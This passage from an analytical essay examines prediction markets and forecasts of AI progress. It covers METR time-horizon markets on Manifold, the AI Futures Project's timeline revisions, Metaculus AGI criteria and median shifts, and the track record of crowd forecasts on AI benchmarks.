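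If Lifland rejects the new tasks, the old ones offer little information about the second half of 2026. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described Time Horizon 1.1 as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models were completing almost all of its tasks. The latest record on the old tasks could then be many months old, and the 12 months that count would extend far back into 2025.

If he accepts them, he needs horizons on the new tasks for all the record models of the previous 12 months. If he combined old scores for the earlier models with new scores for the later ones, the slope would partly reflect the change of tasks. In January, the new tasks alone changed some models' horizons by more than half, and a similar jump in the middle of a 12-month line could easily move the result into another range.

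The old tasks gave 3.7 months up to Opus 4.6, and press reports of the November update gave 3.6 months. Both fall between 3.5 and 4 months, a range traders priced at 17% in March. But neither figure covers the 12 months up to the latest record, as the rules require, and a reduction of only 3% would take the lower one below 3.5. ErnestScribbler found changes of less than 10%, which matter little for judging how fast AI is improving but are large enough to decide the market.

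### The best horizon by August 2026

In Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, traders bet on the longest 50% horizon of any model released by 31 August 2026. The description of the market converts its ranges into doubling times. The starting point is GPT-5, which came out in early August 2025 with a horizon of 2.28 hours on METR's original tasks. There are about 12.8 months between its release and the deadline, so a horizon of h hours at the deadline implies

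doubling time = 12.8 × ln 2 / ln(h / 2.28).

To reach 16 hours, the horizon would have to grow from 2.28 hours by a factor of about 7, or 2.8 doublings. Over the 12.8 months to the deadline, that is one doubling about every 4.5 months. A doubling time of seven months would give a horizon of about 8 hours at the deadline, and a doubling time of four months would give about 21 hours.

The January update made this conversion out of date by raising GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, or 3.57 hours. The market still settles on whatever headline figure METR reports. From the higher starting point, the same horizons correspond to much slower growth.

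| Best horizon by 31 August 2026 | Doubling time if GPT-5 starts at 2.28 hours | Doubling time if GPT-5 starts at 3.57 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 9 months | 17 months |
| 8 hours | 7 months | 11 months |
| 12 hours | 5.3 months | 7.3 months |
| 16 hours | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| 24 hours | 3.7 months | 4.7 months |

The median forecast implied by Manifold prices fell from about 11.5 hours on 13 September 2025 to about 9 hours by 16 December, then later rose.

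| Date | Traders | Median | Probability of 16 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2025 | 13 | 11.5 hours | 30% |
| 16 December 2025 | 26 | 9 hours | 15% |
| 7 February 2026 | 32 | 12.7 hours | 21% |

A likely reason for the drop in the median is that METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes in the autumn, only 25 minutes more than GPT-5. Growth seemed to have returned to the older pace of doubling every seven months. The median recovered after Opus 4.5 scored nearly five hours.

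Some of the recovery probably came from the change of tasks. The new tasks lengthened the measured horizons of the best models, so even a trader whose view of AI progress hadn't changed should have raised their forecast in late January. Raising the December median by 11% to 55%, the increases for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, gives 10 to 14 hours, and the February median of 12.7 hours is within that range. Under the market's own conversion, 12.7 hours implied a doubling time of about 5.2 months, which is faster than the long-run trend. Measured from GPT-5's revised horizon, the doubling time is seven months, so the February median implied no acceleration over that trend.

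METR's next results were well above that path. It estimated Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, almost the median for August, with more than six months to go. METR later estimated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "likely at least 16 hours".

How the market should settle depends on whether Mythos Preview counts as a released model, and the market's rules don't define a release. METR describes its tracker as covering "public frontier AI models", and Mythos Preview appears on the chart, so a market creator who follows METR would count it, but one who thinks a release means anyone can use the model might not. Another complication is that METR tested an early version, which may differ from the one customers received.

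If Mythos Preview counts, every range below 16 hours loses, but a lower bound of 16 hours doesn't show whether the correct range is 16 to 24 hours or the one above it. The rules refer to METR's "headline" result, so the creator could treat 16 hours as the result and choose the 16 to 24 hour range, which traders gave a 16% chance in February. If Mythos Preview doesn't count and no other eligible model did better than Opus 4.6, the market resolves on the figure for Opus 4.6. That figure is about 12 hours, which is the boundary between two ranges, so a difference of a few minutes could determine which range wins.

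The November update came too late to help. The market gave METR until 31 October, two months after the deadline, to publish its results, and METR released the new tasks three weeks later. The rules also let the creator cancel the market if METR stops publishing a headline figure and its later results are hard to compare with those of mid-2025. The judge of the doubling-time market, by contrast, can calculate an answer from old records even if METR publishes nothing more.

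A related Manifold market, *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, had an earlier deadline and more trading. Traders gave a 57% chance to a horizon of 6 to 8 hours, which one of them called "the obvious bet", and 13% to 8 to 16 hours. These odds probably date from before METR published its figure for Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours and fell in the 8 to 16 hour range.

This was a clear miss, but METR's measurement was also very imprecise. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, which overlaps four of the market's six ranges, so traders were partly betting on measurement error. The original tasks may also have limited how high the estimate could go. A trader, JoshYou, pointed out that METR had once pooled the successes of all its AI agents, counting a task as solved if any agent solved it, and that the combined horizon was 16 hours. No single model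 could have scored much higher than that on the original tasks.

### METR's staff and the traders

By mid-December 2025, Nikola had informally polled METR's staff for the online forum LessWrong on how long the best 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. On average, respondents gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 the second, and about half of them were technical researchers. Nikola thought the group might expect slightly faster progress than METR's staff as a whole.

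These answers imply a median of about 22 hours. The record at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, set by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so METR's staff expected about three doublings in 13 months, or one every four to four and a half months. That pace was close to the faster trend from before the autumn, which they evidently expected to return. A commenter on the forum objected that the forecast was far above the recent trend.

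The traders came to nearly the same figures. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has a separate price for each of 18 thresholds, and every threshold the best model exceeds will pay out. On 1 February 2026 the price was 71% for more than 16 hours, 53% for more than 20, 45% for more than 21 and 23% for more than 32, which puts the median at about 20 hours.

| Best 50% horizon in 2026 | METR staff, by mid-December 2025 | Manifold, 1 February 2026 |
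|---|---|---|
| More than 16 hours | 68% | 71% |
| More than 32 hours | 29% | 23% |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone had posted the staff poll in the market's comments, where traders could copy it. The traders also had later information, including a much higher score for Opus 4.5.

The staff's forecasts and the market's prices also measure different things. The staff gave their probabilities on the condition that METR would still be reporting something like its current time horizon at the end of 2026, and they put the chance of that at only about 60%. METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours and didn't know whether its attempts to add more would succeed. The market has no such condition, so shares for more than 16 hours would have paid nothing if METR had stopped publishing before any model passed that mark. Taken literally, the staff's answers imply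 a chance of about 41% (0.6 × 0.68) that METR would report more than 16 hours at the end of the year. A price of 71% makes sense only if traders were more confident that METR would keep measuring, expected a model to pass 16 hours before it stopped, or assumed that the creator would cancel the market.

Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made a similar forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her mid-January median for the end of 2026 as 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 would have led to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. By 5 March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she considered her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

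The later figures suggest that all three forecasts were too low. If the working week that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the thresholds up to 36 hours will pay out. In February, traders gave the 36-hour threshold only an 18% chance. This market's rules refer to METR's measurement without specifying which tasks it uses, so the switch in November is less of an obstacle here than in the doubling-time market.

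A result that forecasters gave a 23% or 29% chance is not very surprising on its own. All three forecasts missed in the same direction, but they relied on the same chart and some of the same people, so together they are little more evidence than a single miss. The new tasks could also explain part of the gap, as they explained part of the rise in the August market.

### A market with an unclear question

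In Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, traders bet on whether METR's time horizons would take more than six months to double during some stretch of at least four months before the start of 2026. The probability was 79% on 14 October 2025 and 84% on 30 October, but it had fallen to 18% by early February 2026. A reader who saw only the October prices could have taken them as strong evidence that AI progress was slowing.

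The traders interpreted the question differently, and they disagreed about a slow stretch after OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. A user called Usaar33 read the title as a question about the rate of growth. From o3 to GPT-5 in August, the record horizon grew by about 0.35% a day. At that rate it doubles in about 198 days (0.693 / 0.0035), or six and a half months. The two releases were almost four months apart, so Usaar33 thought the answer was already yes.

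Mactuary, another user, counted doublings instead. On this reading, the answer is yes only if four months pass without a new model reaching at least twice the horizon of a record from up to six months earlier. By this count, o3 had doubled o1's horizon in April, xAI's Grok 4 had doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in July, and GPT-5 had done the same in August. Each doubling restarted the four-month period. The answer could become yes only if no model reached 220 minutes, twice Grok 4's 110, by 7 December.

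The two readings can lead to opposite answers for the same months because GPT-5's horizon was more than twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but less than twice that of o3.

On 30 November the market's creator, plex, clarified the rules and apologised for not specifying the mathematics more precisely. The market would use the 50% horizon, look back six months, and settle as yes if four months in a row passed without a model doubling the earlier record. This was close to Mactuary's reading but left gaps. Usaar33 asked what happens in a month with no new record, and whether a November model should be compared with o3, the best model of May.

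These gaps turned out not to matter much for the end of 2025. Opus 4.5 came out in late November, less than four months after GPT-5, and scored 289 minutes on METR's original tasks, more than twice the horizon of either Grok 4 or o3. The answer should therefore be no under the clarified rules, though it would still be yes on Usaar33's first reading, because the slow months between April and August had already happened.

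The drop from 84% to 18% therefore has at least two possible causes. The clarification ruled out the reading under which yes had already won, and the result for Opus 4.5 removed the main remaining way for yes to win. Both came between the two prices, so a reader can't tell from the prices how much of the drop came from the Opus 4.5 result, the only one of the two that is evidence about AI.

The market was also very small, with 18 traders and less than 900 mana traded in total. One commenter bet 80 mana on YES. Under the simple formula that Manifold adapted, a bet of that size would move the probability from 50% to 76% in a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares.

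## Forecasts of when general AI will arrive

Forecasters use two main methods to date the arrival of general AI. Some extend METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches a length they consider sufficient. Others, mostly on Metaculus and Manifold, directly forecast when AI will meet written criteria. In 2026 the two methods seemed to disagree, because the best-known trend-based dates became much earlier while the date on one of Metaculus's main AGI questions became later.

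### From a doubling time to a date

Once a forecaster has decided how long a time horizon general AI needs, the rest is arithmetic:

months needed = doubling time × log2(required horizon / present horizon)

The number of doublings needed to get from the present horizon to the required one is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. If the present horizon is 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and the required horizon is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, the ratio is 125, or almost seven doublings. These would take about 25 months at 3.6 months per doubling and about 49 months at seven months per doubling.

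METR's data don't show that a year is the right length, and other choices give quite different dates.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |
| Three working years | 8.6 | 31 months | 60 months |
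| Ten working years | 10.3 | 37 months | 72 months |

Raising the requirement from one year to ten adds only 12 months at the faster pace. Requiring AI to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% adds two doublings if its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, as in the earlier example with β = 1. Those doublings take 7 months at the faster pace and 14 at the slower one.

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If each doubling instead takes r times as long as the one before, and the first takes D months, then n doublings take

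D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r) months.

If every doubling takes 3.6 months, seven doublings take 25 months. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, all seven take 19 months. If each later one takes 10% longer than the last, they take 34 months.

Forecasters call growth superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last (r = 0.9), the total time approaches 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite after three years, and a ten-year horizon would arrive only slightly later than a one-year horizon. With r = 0.95, the horizon would become infinite after six years. A small change in r moves the limit by years, and METR's records are too few and too noisy to settle its value.

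### How the AI Futures Project uses the trend

The AI Futures Project became widely known in April 2025, when *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Many readers took 2027 as the group's forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because the probability distributions had a long tail of late dates.

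The AI Futures Project's next model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, made the dates later still, putting the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's report on Anthropic called this assumption into question eleven months later.

The December model used time horizons to forecast when AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had lowered their estimates of the current doubling time for time horizons, from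 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, after METR changed its tasks and new models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he required for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

The conversion formula gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. If ten doublings were left, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 would bring the forecast forward by 15 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about another 6 months. The shorter doubling time therefore probably accounts for most of the shift in the forecast, though part of the drop in doubling time came from METR's new tasks rather than from new models.

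By August, the group no longer relied mainly on this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

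months needed = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These estimates imply 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

This method's endpoint is less arbitrary because an Automated Coder must by definition be very useful to programmers, but its starting point is much less certain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound on present uplift, while Anthropic's staff had estimated their own at 4 on average in an internal survey. With his other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030 and 4 gives autumn 2027. The authors also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which is easier to observe, but someone still has to guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in.

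*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared events with the AI 2027 scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75%. At 65%, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario places within 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

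### The November 2026 revision

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

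| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

April's and November's dates are not directly comparable because they are for different milestones. Replacing a company's researchers is harder than replacing its programmers, so the change since April is larger than the difference between the dates.

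METR's report was the biggest reason for the revision. From its estimates of a roughly twofold acceleration, about 80% of it due to AI, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They calculated that this put AI's effect on research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The earlier figure of 75% covered many kinds of measurable progress, so it doesn't contradict the five-month lead.

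They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the growth of AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
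| Keep only the runs of the full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it also includes the further speed-up that better AI would bring. Keeping only runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later, because the acceleration was then less steep.

Several of these methods use Anthropic's figures or METR's reading of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent estimates would be. The figure of 1.7 is also uncertain. If the overall factor were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, its contribution would be about 1.24. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. There would then have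 been little reason to revise anything.

Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so someone who thinks a pause or strict regulation is likely would expect later dates even if their model is right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also criticized people for needing METR's report to change their minds, since AI companies had been describing similar progress for months.

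### What Metaculus asks

Metaculus has two long-running questions about the arrival of general AI, both opened in 2020. The easier one now refers to "weakly general" AI, but its original title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had no such qualifier. It requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
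- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

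The system must also be "unified", so a combination of four specialized programs doesn't qualify. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what it sees during the game.

A public demonstration settles the question, and so does a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The question uses the date when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the judges accept it much later.

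The harder question asks when the "first general AI system" will arrive. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges deliberately ask difficult questions and participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. It must score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic and professional fields. It must also solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, on its first attempt.

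The remaining criterion requires general robotic skills, such as assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, according to a summary in a blog post stored by the Longterm Wiki, a reference site. This question has its own "unified" clause, quoted by Matuschak, under which the system should be able to name objects while it builds the model. AI that could do every office job might therefore still fail because it lacked good robot hands. The AI Futures Project's milestones have no such requirement.

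### What the markets ask

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria as the harder Metaculus question. In April 2026 it showed an expected date of 2036, about four years later than the Metaculus median the month before. The two crowds may disagree less than this gap suggests, because Manifold shows an average, and a modest chance of a very late date pulls the average well past the median. The market also had only 23 traders.

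Other markets rely on someone's judgement instead of the tests. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, also on Manifold, referred to the easier Metaculus question but required industry experts to agree that AI had reached that level. One user refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. In March 2025 the market stood at 29%, close to the roughly 25% that Metaculus forecasters gave in July for the same deadline.

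A system could meet a forecasting question's criteria for AGI without being generally intelligent. People can bet on this possibility in the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, whose creator will decide whether the system that settles the harder Metaculus question deserves to be called AGI. In April 2026 the price implied a 76% chance that he would find the criteria too weak, though only seven people had traded.

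Forecasting questions can also depend on whether a company announces that it has developed AGI. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI company would make such a claim during that year. Kalshi and Polymarket have listed real-money contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by a given date. Announcements are easy to check, but they depend on a company's willingness to claim AGI as much as on the abilities of its systems.

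### How the dates on Metaculus moved

When the harder question opened in August 2020, its median was decades away. By the time 1,421 people had forecast on it, Metaculus showed a median of November 2031, with the middle half of the probability between June 2027 and April 2042. The median then moved later, reaching October 2033 in October 2025.

The median forecast on the easier question has also moved both earlier and later. At some point before March 2025 it was 18 October 2025, the date that the creator of the "weak AGI" market on Manifold cited. When the question had 1,516 forecasters, the median was 12 November 2027. In the dated copies since July 2025, the medians of the two questions have moved in opposite directions.

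| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | |
| 20 October 2025 | 9 May 2027 | October 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 15 months later, while the median for the first general AI moved a year earlier. The gap between them shrank from more than six years to about four. An undated copy of the forecasts on the Longterm Wiki fits this pattern, with medians of April 2028 and August 2032.

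### Why the date for weakly general AI moved back

The median forecast for an event that hasn't happened moves later as time passes, even if nobody's view of AI changes. The shift to later dates therefore may not mean that forecasters became more pessimistic just as METR was publishing shorter doubling times.

The curve of 31 August 2025 shows how large this effect is. It gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. Linear interpolation gives about 36% before 26 July 2026. Someone who accepted this curve, and then learned only that no qualifying system had appeared by that day, should drop the 36% and rescale the remaining 64% to 100%. Their new median would be in mid-2029, when the old curve reaches 68% (36% plus half of 64%).

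The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, almost a year earlier than this calculation gives. Forecasters therefore seem to have become slightly more optimistic about progress, though the passing of time hid the change. The calculation is approximate, because a curve that bends between the three known points could give a date some months earlier, and a little probability can reasonably stay on past dates in case the judges later accept a system that already exists. Still, the passing of time alone can account for the whole 16-month delay.

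The passage of time shifts forecasts for the harder question much less, because forecasters had put little probability on AI of that kind arriving during the months that passed. Optimism about progress could therefore show up as an earlier date on that question.

This pattern also counts against the idea that the forecasters had stopped trusting benchmarks. Such doubts are common, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* explains them at length. But forecasters who shared them should also have moved their forecasts for the harder question later, probably by more, since it requires expertise in many fields and work with physical objects. Large advances in robotics could have offset this.

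The Metaculus question page has little direct evidence of such doubts about real work. Users can vote on the factors that affect an answer. On 30 October 2025, the factor closest to these doubts, AI agents reliably completing chains of more than 50 steps, had one vote. A Chinese war over Taiwan had 27, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna had 22.

The game *Montezuma's Revenge* better explains why nobody had settled the question. A Manifold trader who bet 500 mana against weak AGI by the end of 2025 gave the game and the requirement for a unified system as his reasons. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a post on a personal website, argues that AI met the spirit of the question years ago and that the game keeps it open. Higher SAT scores and longer time horizons don't get a system through the game's 24 rooms, and AI companies have little commercial reason to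 work on it.

The game alone may not be the obstacle, though. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median of April 2026 for learning it in under 30 minutes, far less than the 100 hours allowed for weakly general AI. The median date for weakly general AI was then about 18 months later. The comparison is weak because only 62 people had forecast on the game question, but it suggests that forecasters expected a specialized program to learn the game well before anyone publicly showed a single system meeting all the criteria.

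The SAT criterion could also cause trouble. Models train on huge amounts of internet text, which probably includes more than ten SAT exams, but outsiders can't easily check. A strict judge might reject a system that everyone else considers good enough.

These criteria have applied since 2020, so they can't by themselves explain a change in 2026. They matter because months of rapid progress can pass without resolving the question, and each such month moves the median later.

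A change in who was forecasting could also have contributed. The number of people who had ever forecast on the easier question rose only 8%, from 1,674 in August 2025 to about 1,800 in July 2026, but newer forecasts count for much more under Metaculus's published formula. The weight of the nth forecast, counting from the oldest, is proportional to e^√n, so with 1,700 forecasts, the newest 60 or so carry half the total weight.

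A few dozen people can therefore move the median a long way, which may be why it jumped by five months between the copies dated 20 and 30 October 2025. Old forecasts can also keep counting for 18 years, because the question closes in 2200 and Metaculus withdraws a forecast only after 10% of the question's lifetime.

The number of forecasters doesn't show whether newcomers were more pessimistic than existing forecasters. To explain both medians, newcomers would have had to expect weakly general AI later and full general AI sooner than the others did. That combination would be odd unless different people answered the two questions, so a change in who was forecasting is more likely to explain sudden jumps than the whole shift.

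The July medians predate METR's report on Anthropic, so they don't reflect the evidence that moved Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

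## How crowd forecasts about AI have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of when general AI will arrive until it does, but thousands of narrower questions about AI have resolved. Crowds have usually beaten simple baselines on these questions, though Metaculus forecasters have done worse on AI than on other subjects. Crowds have often underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, and overestimated it on several other measures.

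### Metaculus questions up to 2023

A July 2021 review covered 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, of which 41 had yes-or-no answers, 16 had numerical answers and 7 had dates as answers. The reviewer used the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious.

On the yes-or-no questions, the community expected 17 or 18 of the 41 developments to happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5%. The community's Brier score was 0.203. Someone who answered 27% every time, the share that happened, would have scored slightly better, at 0.196. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but excess optimism did worsen the community's score, which would have improved to about 0.18 if every forecast had been 16 points lower. Some of the developments failed to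 happen for mundane reasons. For example, nobody tried the benchmark, or a team met the technical requirement but didn't submit the result to a journal, which the question also required.

On the numerical questions, eight answers indicated faster progress than forecast and eight indicated slower, so there was no bias in either direction. But only two of the 16 fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer would be 0.2%, so the forecasters were probably much too confident. Both of the answers that fell in the middle half were counts of papers published on a topic, which are fairly easy to extrapolate. One of the other forecasts missed because bitcoin miners drove up the price of graphics processors.

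Six of the seven date questions resolved early. This is weak evidence of fast progress, because questions that resolve early enter such a sample first.

In March 2023, another analyst reported a Brier score of 0.237 for the community prediction on AI questions and called it close to random. Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset of its AI questions, and published its own analysis of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about numbers or dates. The yes-or-no questions had 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and the others had 13,683 from 1,114. Lower is better on both scores below.

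| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (continuous ranked probability score) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No information | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The community's score was 17% better than the no-information baseline on yes-or-no questions and 44% better on numbers and dates, so "close to random" was too harsh. But its score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI was far worse than its average of about 0.126 on all the site's yes-or-no questions at the time. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder. It also simulated a perfectly calibrated community, which scored worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions almost a quarter of the time. The result is therefore compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it.

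The Metaculus Prediction did better than the community on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on the others. It pushed forecasts towards the extremes to correct for biases in human judgement, which makes them worse when a crowd is already too confident. In the discussion that followed, Metaculus acknowledged that the community had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst, which matches the 2021 finding. Metaculus also warned that its AI category includes laws, company strategy and export bans, so a good average score doesn't guarantee a good forecast of what AI will be able to do.

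In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with prize money on AI progress. Prieto (2023) scored the Metaculus Prediction at closing time for the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. He used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over a question's range gets 0. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, and about 70% of them scored above 0. The average for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17.

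That 70% is better than it sounds. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three, because it gives the rare totals less than an even share. The comparison with 2.17 may be unfair, because many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. But within the tournament, Prieto found no sign that longer-range forecasts scored worse. He thinks the questions may have been harder, or may have attracted less careful forecasting despite the prizes.

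Overall, the forecasts erred about equally in both directions. The breakdown by subject in the analysis on Open Philanthropy's site (2023) is more informative.

| Subject | Example | Forecasts compared with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Too low |
| Computing power | Processor performance per dollar | Too high |
| Publications | New papers in a subfield | Too high |
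| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, but could be chance |

Prieto was cautious about concluding that AI was improving on tests faster than it was affecting the world. Some of the computing questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on when conferences take place. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after.

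When forecasts were too high, they were often far too high. In those cases, the true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. The 2021 review found the same overconfidence, which appeared here even though the tournament paid people to be careful.

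### When benchmark scores jumped

The largest misses came from another platform, Hypermind, which pays its forecasters for accuracy. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts there of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the crowd predicted 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of the forecasts. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on recognising video and somewhat slower on resisting deliberately misleading images.

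The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the question resolved. Had the question resolved a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. The forecasters were still wrong to give such a jump almost no chance. Hypermind's software limited how widely people could spread their probabilities on some questions, but this explains only part of the mistake. Steinhardt separately paid an experienced forecasting group that had no such limit, and it gave only about a 25% chance that the record would exceed 50.3% even by 2026, four years later.

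Metaculus did better in the next round. In July 2022, just after the jump, its users forecast the MATH and MMLU records for June 2023. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) found that both outcomes were well within the range they expected. They had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. Hypermind's crowd made its forecasts a month later, and the MMLU outcome again fell far outside its range. Metaculus users may have learned from the surprise, but two questions are very little evidence for that. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also gave low probabilities to the benchmark scores that AI later reached.

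### The AI Digest survey for 2025

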